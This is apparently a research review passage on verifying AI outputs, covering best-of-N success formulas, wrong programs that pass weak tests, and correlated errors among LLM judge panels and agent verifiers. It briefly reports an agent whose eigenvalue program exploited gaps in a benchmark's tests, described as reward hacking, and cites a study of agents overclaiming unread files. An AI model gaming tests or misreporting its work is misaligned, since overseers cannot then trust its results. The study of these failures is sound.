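Training may matter more than size. *ThinkTwice* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B both to solve problems and to refine its answers. The model's average score after refinement was 71.88%, 4.5 points higher than with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. But a problem counts as solved if any of four refinements is correct, so the score measures coverage and doesn't show that refinement beats a vote among sampled answers.

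### Tasks without a vote

Answer voting cannot be used for proofs, essays and most programs. Mirzaei accepts that critique may do better on such tasks, where the alternative is to submit one draft unchecked. Little evidence from debate supports this. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated summaries of news articles, and the summaries' overlap with human-written ones barely changed over three rounds.

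Programming contests provide a better test because a test suite hidden from the model can score the final program. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model to write, check and revise programs. During an early stage of training, the model only judged programs, and the share of correct programs among those it accepted rose from about 78% to 89%.

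They then tested the trained model on 456 hard problems. With about 160,000 tokens per problem, repeatedly checking and revising one program solved about 49%. Writing several programs and submitting the one with the most favorable verdicts solved about 45%. Revision still solved more at larger token budgets but leveled off at about 55%. Running 16 separate chains of revision and choosing among their programs solved about 61%, using 7.6 million tokens per problem.

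This is good evidence that a trained model can gain more from revising a program than from writing new ones. But both approaches rely on the model's own verdicts, so the experiment compares two ways of using critique rather than critique with no critique.

The budget is probably best split between new attempts and checks. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) estimates that, as the budget grows, the number of solutions should increase 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. In the programming study, extra checks had a modest effect. With eight programs per problem and no revision, raising the number of verdicts per program from one to eight increased the share of problems solved from about 43% to 48%. For about 54% of problems, at least one of the eight programs was correct.

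## Code and software agents chosen by imperfect tests and verdicts

Anyone can run a program and see whether its output is right, but a test suite tries only some of the inputs the program may receive. In HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, one task is to return the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests use only whole numbers. Tests are imperfect verifiers, much like models that give verdicts, and writing more programs does not make the tests stricter.

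### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, were the first to state clearly how imperfect tests limit a system that writes programs until one passes. They had models write at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each task in MBPP, another set of basic problems. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites as the ground truth.

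With unlimited attempts, a model can keep generating programs until one passes the tests. Its accuracy depends on the share of its passing programs that are correct, and this share was lower for weaker models. For many of them, it was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match GPT-4o. Most of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

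More attempts can also do harm, because a wrong program that passes may end up in use. Suppose a correct program is worth 1, a wrong one −c, and submitting nothing 0. If a share π of passing programs is correct, submitting one is worth π − c(1 − π) on average, which is positive only when π is above c/(1 + c). If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, π must be above 80%.

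At that cost, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the experiment, even though attempts were free. The models write correct programs for the easy tasks within a few attempts. The remaining tasks are mostly hard, and the programs that eventually pass their tests are more often wrong. At lower costs, the best number was much higher for some models. Even without such costs, the benefit of extra attempts tends to fade early. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) examined 185 collections of answers ranked by a verifier's score and found that the median accuracy came within about three points of its best by the tenth answer.

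### The success formula for best-of-N

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for the limit when a model makes N independent attempts at a task, each correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a share τ of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones (the false-acceptance rate). The system submits one of the accepted answers at random, or fails if there are none.

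On any one attempt, the probability that the answer is both correct and accepted is

a = τp,

and the probability that it is accepted at all is

s = τp + f(1 − p).

The verifier rejects all N answers with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Choosing an accepted answer at random is the same as shuffling the answers and taking the first accepted one. That answer is correct with probability a/s, however many rejected answers came before it. The probability of success is therefore

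S_N = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so success approaches a/s. Coverage, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N, approaches 100%. Imperfect selection causes the gap between the two.

The table shows both for a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones.

| Attempts | Coverage, 1 in 5 correct | Success, 1 in 5 correct | Coverage, 1 in 50 correct | Success, 1 in 50 correct |
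|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 10% | 7% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 18% | 11% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% | 87% | 16% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% | 100% | 16% |

The same verifier gives a ceiling of 69% on the easier task and 16% on the harder one, because the harder task produces far more wrong answers than correct ones. To raise the harder task's ceiling to 69%, the verifier would have to accept only 0.8% of wrong answers instead of 10%. Harder tasks therefore need more accurate checking, and extra attempts cannot compensate for a verifier that accepts too many wrong answers.

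Extra verdicts can raise the ceiling if their errors are independent. As with proofs, each favorable verdict then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by τ/f, which is 9 here. Requiring two favorable verdicts raises the ceiling on the harder task from 16% to 62%. Requiring three raises it to 94%, but the verifier then rejects 27% of correct answers.

If 30% of all solutions from the terminal agents in the first section were correct, about half of those that passed the agents' own checks would be correct. An agent that kept trying until its check passed would therefore be correct at most about half the time.

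### Why stronger models need stricter tests

A verifier's false-acceptance rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs but 31% of GPT-4o's. This is likely because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs.

Iyengar presents this as a replication of the earlier work, but the two studies measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is higher for weaker models. Both results can be true because a strong model writes few wrong programs. Suppose the weaker model is right 10% of the time, the stronger one is right 90% of the time, and every correct program passes. Out of 1,000 programs, the weaker model would have 100 correct passes and about 14 wrong ones, so 12% of its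 passes would be wrong. The stronger model would have 900 correct passes and 31 wrong ones, or about 3%. The stronger model's passing programs are still more reliable, but the tests catch a smaller share of its errors, so anyone who switches to a new model has to measure the verifier again.

### Results on contest programs and software agents

Tasks differ in difficulty, so the formula needs a separate p for each. On 128 competition mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but actual coverage was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With up to 10,000 attempts, coverage reached 98%, while the accuracy of a vote among the answers stayed near 43%.

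Iyengar used 140 problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest tasks, with the public tests, which contestants can see, as the verifier and the full test suites as the ground truth. On most problems the public tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many. The main limit was coverage, since none of the three models ever solved most of the problems. Raising the budget 64-fold increased success from 2.9% to 15.3%.

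For software agents, the test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported by users of open-source software. An agent from R2E-Gym, a 2025 project, had attempted 492 of them at least 22 times each. A model then read each proposed change, without running it, and estimated how likely it was to be correct.

With a single attempt, submitting only changes that the verifier rated above 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct changes and there was no other attempt to submit instead. Of the thresholds tested, a lenient one worked best with two attempts and a stricter one with four or more. With two or more attempts, however, always submitting the highest-rated change worked better than any of these thresholds. The benchmark gives zero for both a wrong change and no change, so withholding a change can lower the score but never raise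 it. A company that would have to repair the damage from a wrong change might still prefer a threshold.

Iyengar measures the error rates on a small set of tasks with known answers, then uses the formula to decide how to divide a budget between attempts and checks, so the method still needs some ground truth. Across the settings tested, some version of this method came within 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The next section discusses the paper's condition under which repeated judging lowers the ceiling.

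### An agent that ranks its own runs

Even a checker that makes many mistakes can help an agent choose among several complete runs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a Stanford-led team, describes a way to rank runs without training a verifier.

1. The checking model reads the task and the records of two runs, and rates each run from 1 to 20 for correctness.
2. Instead of keeping only the most probable rating, the method takes the model's probability for every rating and computes the average. If the model puts 60% on 18 and 40% on 17, the score is 17.6. If it puts 60% on 18 and 40% on 14, the score is 16.4. Ordinary ratings would give both runs an 18.
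3. The model repeats this eight times for each of three criteria: whether the run meets all the requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. The method averages the 24 scores and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Call it R.
4. The difference between two runs' scores gives the probability that the first is better, 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).
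5. In a tournament, each run first meets two others, once in first position and once in second, to cancel out any preference for a position. The remaining comparisons are against the leaders, and the run with the highest average probability wins.

The probabilities mostly help by breaking ties, which occurred in 26.7% of comparisons with ordinary ratings. In one task, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One run compared the two queries' output on the real database. The other took the original query's output from an altered copy, and its new query failed the hidden test. Over 100 repetitions, ordinary five-point ratings tied 88 times and favored the correct run 12 times. The 20-point average favored the correct run 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Breaking the ordinary ratings' ties by coin flip would have picked the correct run about 56 times. But the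 ordinary ratings never favored the wrong run, so averaging enough of them would also have favored the correct one.

Repeating a weaker model's evaluation improved accuracy less than giving it a stronger model's critique. On pairs of runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for terminal agents, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the correct run 74.7% of the time with one evaluation and 77.5% with sixteen. Kwok and colleagues attribute the small gain to biases that the evaluations share on harder pairs. When GPT-5.5 wrote the critique and Gemini 2.5 Flash used it to score the runs, a single evaluation was right 80.1% of the time.

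### What the baseline was

In the original July 2026 paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked other models' runs. In August, the team had DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, rank five of its own runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an updated version of the benchmark. Success rose from 79% to 88%. The table compares this self-critique with two of the cross-model results. The last column shows coverage, the success rate if the best run were always chosen.

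| Runs | Checker | Average single run | After ranking | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, five runs, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| Three models, one run each, SWE-bench Verified | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, five runs, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | itself | 79% | 88% | 96.6% |

DeepSeek's ranking captured about half of the possible gain, compared with 38% and 25% in the other two rows. This shows that self-critique can help choose among runs, even though the same agent might be too lenient when deciding whether to accept a single run. The comparison doesn't show that models are better at judging their own work, since the tasks differ and Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older model.

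The baselines make some of these gains look larger than they are. On SWE-bench Verified, the 76.1% baseline is the average of three models, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8% alone. The improvement over always using that model is 1.4 points, or about seven tasks. The improvement in the first row is three tasks out of 89.

For DeepSeek, the 79% baseline is equivalent to choosing one of the five runs at random. Comparing the tournament's result with this baseline is a fair way to measure the value of ranking, because both figures use the same runs. The comparison doesn't show whether five runs and a tournament are the best use of the computation, since a single run uses less than a fifth as much. The baseline also depends on the program that operates the agent. According to noze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, DeepSeek reported 82.7% for the July 31 version of the model using DeepSeek's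 own program. Against that baseline, the gain would be about five points instead of nine.

### Reading a run and running the code

All of these rankings come from reading the proposed changes. The 2025 verifier from R2E-Gym rated a correct change above a wrong one for the same task about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a similar 74.7% for a single comparison, though on different tasks. Such rankings can still be quite useful. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software problems, Kwok and colleagues raised success from 23.5% to 33.0% by ranking several proposed changes.

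But a record may leave out information a checker needs, such as whether the final files work. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a verifier that runs checks and tested it on the same 445 DeepSeek runs. They replayed each run's commands to rebuild the final state of the computer. A model then listed the task's requirements without seeing the agent's account of its work, so the agent could not lower the standard. Under other prompts, the model proposed a check for each requirement, ran it, and reviewed whether the result was conclusive.

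An ordinary program combines the results. It rejects a run if a required check conclusively fails, and verifies it only if every check succeeds. If some checks are impossible or inconclusive, the run gets a rank in between. This resembles the any-flaw rule, except that rejecting a run requires conclusive evidence of a flaw.

All five runs passed the official test on 50 of the 89 tasks, and none passed on three others. The choice of run matters only on the remaining 36.

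| How the run was chosen | Checking model | Tasks solved, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | none | about 20 |
| Reading the records | GPT-5.6 Luna | 24 |
| Reading the records | DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 28 |
| Running checks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 30 |

Running checks solved six more tasks than reading did with the same model, but part of this difference may come from how the comparison was set up. GPT-5.6 Luna does not provide the probabilities of its ratings, which the reading method mainly relies on. With DeepSeek, which does provide them, reading came within about two tasks of the new verifier. Sun and colleagues also count a task as solved if a correct run ties for first place, which is lenient when several runs get the same verdict. Running checks takes tens of minutes per run, while reading takes seconds per comparison, so the same time might have allowed more runs or more readings.

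Sun and colleagues explain the reading method's lower score by pointing out that 77% of its scores lay between 0.45 and 0.55. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the tournament formula pushes averages toward one half. Even a run with a perfect score against four runs with the lowest possible score would average only 0.73.

Running the code also leaves some errors uncaught, and the verifier missed six of the 36 tasks. On two, it approved a wrong run because it treated the agent's own output as correct, for example by testing a repaired database against itself. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made the same mistake on the database. On two others, the verifier read a requirement too literally and rejected the only correct run. One of those runs had imported a standard Python module that the task did not list. On the last two, the verifier could not run the decisive checks.

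Running checks sometimes reveals a flaw in the official test. One task asked for a fast program to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector, which must satisfy a stated equation. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one, with some very large entries, for which the program's answer broke the equation. The program had received full marks because the official correctness tests use only one random matrix of each size and the speed test ignores the answers. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited the test. The agent's own trials had produced a similar failure, and it kept the faulty code, but this is evidence only of carelessness. When a benchmark has such gaps, a verifier that correctly rejects a faulty program can be marked as raising a false alarm.

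Sun and colleagues also gave the verifier to an agent while it worked, with GPT-5.6 Luna as both agent and checker. The agent received any counterexamples and could then correct its work, so this was self-critique supported by code execution.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agent alone | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
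| CyberGym (finding software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

In total, the agent solved 30 tasks only with the checks and nine only without them. None of the three differences is statistically significant alone, but a split of 30 to nine is unlikely to be due to chance. On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about e^−34.6, far too little to notice by ordinary numerical comparison. The verifier found the error by analysis, and the agent corrected it. But the checks made each run take about ten times as long, and the experiment did not test an agent that spent the extra time on new attempts.

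## Panels of judges and the mistakes they share

Asking one model for more verdicts mostly repeats that model's mistakes. Asking several different models works if they make different mistakes, but researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether they do. One group combined 33 weak verifiers and came within about four points of perfect selection. Another study found that the votes of nine leading models were worth about as much as two independent votes.

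### Estimating accuracy from agreement

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2026) describes Weaver, a system for best-of-N selection. Llama 3.3 70B writes 100 answers to each question, and 33 open models score every answer. Some of the 33 are judges, which reason in writing and then accept or reject the answer. The others are reward models, trained to give numerical scores, usually from examples of human preferences.

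The simplest way to combine the scores is to average them, but the verifiers' individual success rates differed by up to 37.5 points. When the researchers used the full set of correct answers to fit a weight for each verifier, the weighted score beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points. With labels for only 1% of the questions, the same fitting methods became much less accurate. Weaver therefore estimates most of what it needs without labels, in four steps.

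1. It rescales each verifier's scores to run from 0 to 1 and turns them into accept-or-reject verdicts. The cutoff comes from labeled answers to about 1% of the questions, or five to ten questions per benchmark.
2. It drops verifiers that give nearly the same verdict every time. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, it drops any verifier whose acceptance rate is outside that range. On harder sets it drops those that accept more than 80% of answers, and on easier sets those that accept fewer than 20%.
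3. It estimates each remaining verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree.
4. It uses these estimates to weight the verdicts, calculates the probability that each answer is correct, and submits the most probable one.

The third step can work without an answer key because accurate verifiers have a reason to agree. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, which Weaver estimates from the labeled questions. Verifier i accepts a share a_i of correct answers and a share b_i of flawed ones. If two verifiers err independently, both accept an answer with probability

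π · a_i · a_j + (1 − π) · b_i · b_j.

Two verifiers with unrelated verdicts would both accept with a probability equal to the product of their acceptance rates. Subtracting that product leaves the excess agreement,

π · (1 − π) · (a_i − b_i) · (a_j − b_j).

With three verifiers there are three such equations and three unknown differences. Suppose half of the answers are correct and verifiers A, B and C each accept half of all answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, each pair would agree to accept 25% of answers. Suppose instead that A and B both accept 37%, A and C 29%, and B and C 28%, so the excesses are 0.12, 0.04 and 0.03. Then A's squared difference is 0.12 × 0.04 / (0.03 × 0.25) = 0.64, so its difference is 0.8. A must therefore accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of flawed ones. The same calculation gives 80% and 20% for B, and 60% and 40% for C. An acceptance by A multiplies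 the odds that an answer is correct by 9, while one by C multiplies them by only 1.5.

Weaver has far more pairs than unknowns, so it searches for the accuracies that best fit all the pairs. The equations fit equally well if every verifier is wrong more often than right, so the method must also assume that most verifiers are better than chance. The independence assumption is more troublesome, because two verifiers that both favor long answers would also agree more often than unrelated ones, and the calculation would count their shared bias as accuracy.

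Weaver was tested on competition mathematics (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), and two sets of exam questions from many subjects (MMLU College and the harder MMLU Pro).

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Answer voting, 100 answers | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% |
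| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

Weaver averaged 87.7% accuracy, compared with 72.2% for answer voting and 86.7% for single answers from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that is now several generations old. Simply averaging the reward models' scores did worse than a single answer on two of the four sets. Weaver takes a lot of computation, since 33 verifiers scoring 100 answers make 3,300 evaluations per question, but a small model trained to predict its scores kept 98.7% of its accuracy.

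Agreement among verifiers was also a useful sign of reliability. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and Chen report in *Weaver* that the collective choice on GPQA Diamond was right 91% of the time when at least 20 verifiers agreed, and 48% when they split evenly.

### How much the weights owe to labels

Weaver uses few labels but depends heavily on them. On GPQA Diamond, it scored only 52.0% when it kept every verifier, less than five points above answer voting. Dropping verifiers with extreme acceptance rates raised this to 72.7%. Accuracy was also 52.0% when Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a fixed cutoff of 0.5 instead of cutoffs chosen from labels. Most of the gain on these questions therefore came from choosing which verifiers to drop and where to set the cutoffs for the rest.

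The best way to drop verifiers also varied. On MATH500, removing only those that rejected nearly everything gave 93.4%, while removing only those that accepted nearly everything gave 83.4%, about the same as answer voting. The researchers had already used labels to narrow the pool, leaving out reward models that ranked answers no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions.

The GPQA result is less secure than the others. Iyengar reanalyzed the released data and found that the answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86–93% of the time on MATH-500 but only about 43% of the time on GPQA. The GPQA figure is no better than for a single answer and worse than the 46–49% from using one judge's verdict. The released scores may come from a different version of the system, but neither paper explains the gap. It is also somewhat unclear which questions were used, since the Weaver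 paper lists 646 and GPQA Diamond has 198.

An earlier system uses no weights. *Multi-Agent Verification* (Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du, 2025) gives each verifier one aspect of the answer to check, such as arithmetic, logic or units. The verifiers are Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini with different prompts. Each approval counts as one vote, and the system submits whichever of 16 answers gets the most votes. In one example, three of five verifiers found the mistake in a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The one that checked unit conversions approved the solution because there were no units to convert, and another approved it without working through the steps.

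The system beat answer voting in 25 of 32 comparisons across eight models and four tests, tied in one, and lost in six. It mainly helped weaker models. Mistral-7B scored 36.7% on MMLU-Pro with the verifiers and 25.7% with answer voting. GPT-4o, the strongest of the eight, never did better with the verifiers than with voting. The method also needs labels, because Lifshitz and colleagues chose the set of verifiers for each test based on its results on 64 to 100 other questions. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the method as a baseline for Weaver, it averaged 71.6%, slightly below answer voting.

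### Nine models worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far judges share their mistakes. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The ground truth was the most common label among 100 human annotators.

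To count the independent votes in such a panel, record each judge's result on each item as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose these records all have variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' records is φ. The sum of k records has k variance terms of σ² and k(k − 1) covariance terms of φσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's average,

σ² · (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

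The average of n independent judges would have variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes, a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The nine judges had an average correlation of φ = 0.391, so they were equivalent to n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges with the same average correlation would move n toward its limit of 1/φ, or about 2.6, so any number of them would add less than half a vote.

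Kohli then estimated how accurate the panel would be if its members erred independently, using each judge's pattern of mistakes on items with low, moderate, or high disagreement among the human annotators. Simulated panels with those error rates were right about 94% of the time, but the real panel was right only 72.0% of the time. Results were similar on three more tests: SNLI, which has the same format as MNLI; AlphaNLI, which asks which of two hypotheses better explains some observations; and RewardBench, which asks which of two responses is better.

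| Test | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time. The judges shared a tendency to report contradictions too often, and false contradictions made up 51% of the mistakes on the items that every judge got wrong.

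Choosing judges from different companies did little to prevent shared mistakes. The correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.389 between models from different families. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. Changing the wording and raising the sampling temperature had almost no effect. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

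Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

The tested weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. One method, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's accuracy from agreement between judges, without labels, much as Weaver does. It reduced accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Another method weighted each judge by its measured accuracy and gained 0.2 points. Kohli concludes that no weighting can overcome the correlation, but the results don't support that strong a claim. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Identifying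 the best judge requires labels, though, and the tested methods still gave some weight to weaker judges.

### What a larger panel adds

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, September 2026) extended the measurement to 32 models on the same three sentence tasks. By Kish's formula, the 32 models were equivalent to about as many independent judges as Kohli's nine.

Scoring each label as right or wrong doesn't measure whether a panel reproduces the way people disagree. If 60% of annotators choose one label, 30% another and 10% the third, a good panel would split in roughly those proportions. The researchers also asked how many randomly chosen human labels would approximate the full set of 100 as well as the panel did.

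| Measure | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, counting right and wrong | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Equivalent number of human labels | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Projected limit for an unlimited panel | 2.39 | 3.99 | 3.66 |

Judges do somewhat better by this measure, but the panel of 32 already reached at least 94% of the projected limit. Doubling the panel to 64 would add at most about a tenth of a human label.

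Replacing judges helped more than adding them. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. In all eight tests, including one on rating the toxicity of online comments, some replacement increased both accuracy and the variety of the panel's errors. When they chose replacements to maximize variety, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They removed models ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy and added models ranked between 15th and 32nd. A strong judge that repeats another strong judge's mistakes can therefore help a panel less than a weaker one that makes different mistakes. However, the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

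### Repeated verdicts from one model

Verdicts from a single model are even more alike. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. Each model judged each answer ten times, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary. They calculated the correlation between a model's repeated verdicts separately for correct and flawed answers, so that it would not just reflect the model's ability to tell them apart.

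On the main set of questions, the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The table shows results for three of the models when they could compare each answer with a reference answer.

| Judge | Correlation | Worth of 10 verdicts | Worth of 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.503 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.717 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
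| Gemma-4-26B | 0.878 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.14 |

Larger models were not consistently more or less repetitive than smaller ones. Most of the models gave their judgments without extended reasoning, and long critiques might vary more.

Newer judges also tend to give the same verdict when they judge the same item again. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each of 774 reports admitted that the agent writing it had not read all its assigned files. It judged each report eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports. This consistency makes results easier to reproduce, but it also means that a vote across readings would change few verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran 50 trials per question and found that additional trials helped less after about 20.

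This dependence also undermines attempts to estimate accuracy from agreement alone. Zhang and Martinez fitted a standard model that treats a judge's repeated verdicts as independent once the true label is known. In all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, the model underestimated the sum of the false-acceptance and false-alarm rates, typically by 0.31, because it treated consistent verdicts as evidence of accuracy. Weaver makes the same kind of assumption about different verifiers, where the dependence is weaker but, on Kohli's evidence, still large.

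When judging answers to the harder question set without a reference answer, all seven models accepted flawed answers at least as often as correct ones. A majority vote over such verdicts would not separate good answers from bad, however many were combined.

But Kish's formula describes averages, so it does not apply directly to the any-flaw rule. In Zhang and Martinez's model, each answer has its own probability of passing a check, and the correlation determines how much that probability varies between answers. Suppose a critic accepts half of flawed answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. Their model then gives the following results for ten checks under the any-flaw rule.

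| Checks | Flawed answers caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 50% | 5% |
| Ten, correlation 0 | 99.9% | 40% |
| Ten, correlation 0.5 | 82% | 14% |
| Ten, correlation 0.9 | 57% | 6% |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten checks are worth fewer than two independent votes but still catch most flawed answers. At 0.9, repeating the check adds almost nothing. Correlation also reduces false alarms, as it did when GPT-5-mini checked proofs twelve times.

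### When a majority makes acceptance less reliable

Besides adding little, extra votes can lower the quality of what a verifier accepts. The limit on best-of-N success, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, depends on the ratio of the verifier's two acceptance rates. Let T_k be the probability that a majority of k verdicts accepts a correct answer, and F_k the probability that it accepts a flawed one. Iyengar shows that, for a given question, k verdicts lower the limit compared with one verdict exactly when

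F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

Voting does harm when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. A rise in false acceptances alone does not make voting harmful, because true acceptances may rise by a larger factor.

A majority vote exaggerates whatever most judges think of an answer, as in the earlier example of nine proof critics, so its effect depends on whether most judges or only a few tend to accept wrong answers.

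Iyengar tested this on the verdicts of eight judges from the Weaver data, sending each call to a judge chosen at random. The table shows the change from one call to nine.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of flawed answers | × 1.052 (50.7% to 53.4%) | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.026 (93.1% to 95.5%) | × 1.07 |
| Questions on which the limit fell | 61% | at most 14% |
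| Average limit | 71.8% to 71.7% | 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Change in success with 64 answers | almost none | +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had accepted half of the wrong answers independently of the others, only about 15% would have been accepted by that many. On GPQA, most wrong answers were not accepted by a majority, so voting removed many of them.

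This is evidence against the idea that mathematics always favors combined critiques. The harm on MATH-500 was very small, though. If half of the answers were correct, the pooled rates imply that the correct share of accepted answers would fall from 64.7% to 64.1%, so the extra calls mainly wasted computation. The wider pool of verifiers did contain useful information, since choosing by Weaver's score did considerably better on MATH-500 than choosing by the judges' votes.

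### Why some panels succeed

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different families solve each problem without seeing each other's work, then took the most common answer. Errors had a correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 between models from the same family, and 0.68 between repeated answers from one model. By Kish's formula, four models with a correlation of 0.47 are equivalent to only 1.66 independent votes.

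The panel was still much better than a single model at choosing among 12 answers written by Qwen3-235B. On OlympiadBench, a set of 674 olympiad problems, the panel's choices were correct 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for voting among the 12 answers and 62.2% for scoring by a single model. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the panel reached 56.7%, voting 36.7% and the single model 30.0%. The panel's score there equaled coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the 12 answers was correct. Stronger members do not explain the whole advantage, because on the same AIME problems a panel of different models beat repeated answers from one equally accurate model by 12.5 to 16.7 points.

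Kish's formula counts only whether each model was wrong, and two models can be wrong in different ways. The probability that all M models give the same wrong answer is, in Liu's account,

sᴹ · P(all M are wrong),

where s is the probability that a model that errs gives the most popular wrong answer. If s is one half, four models that are all wrong agree on that answer only one time in sixteen. An accept-or-reject verdict has only one wrong value, so s is 1 and wrong verdicts always add up. Panels that vote on verdicts therefore suffer the full effect of correlated errors, while those that vote on open-ended answers often escape it.

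Multiple-choice questions fall between the two. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0% of AIME problems and 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, but on 3.0% of the multiple-choice questions in GPQA and 14.3% of those in MMLU-Pro. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 70.2% on MMLU-Pro.

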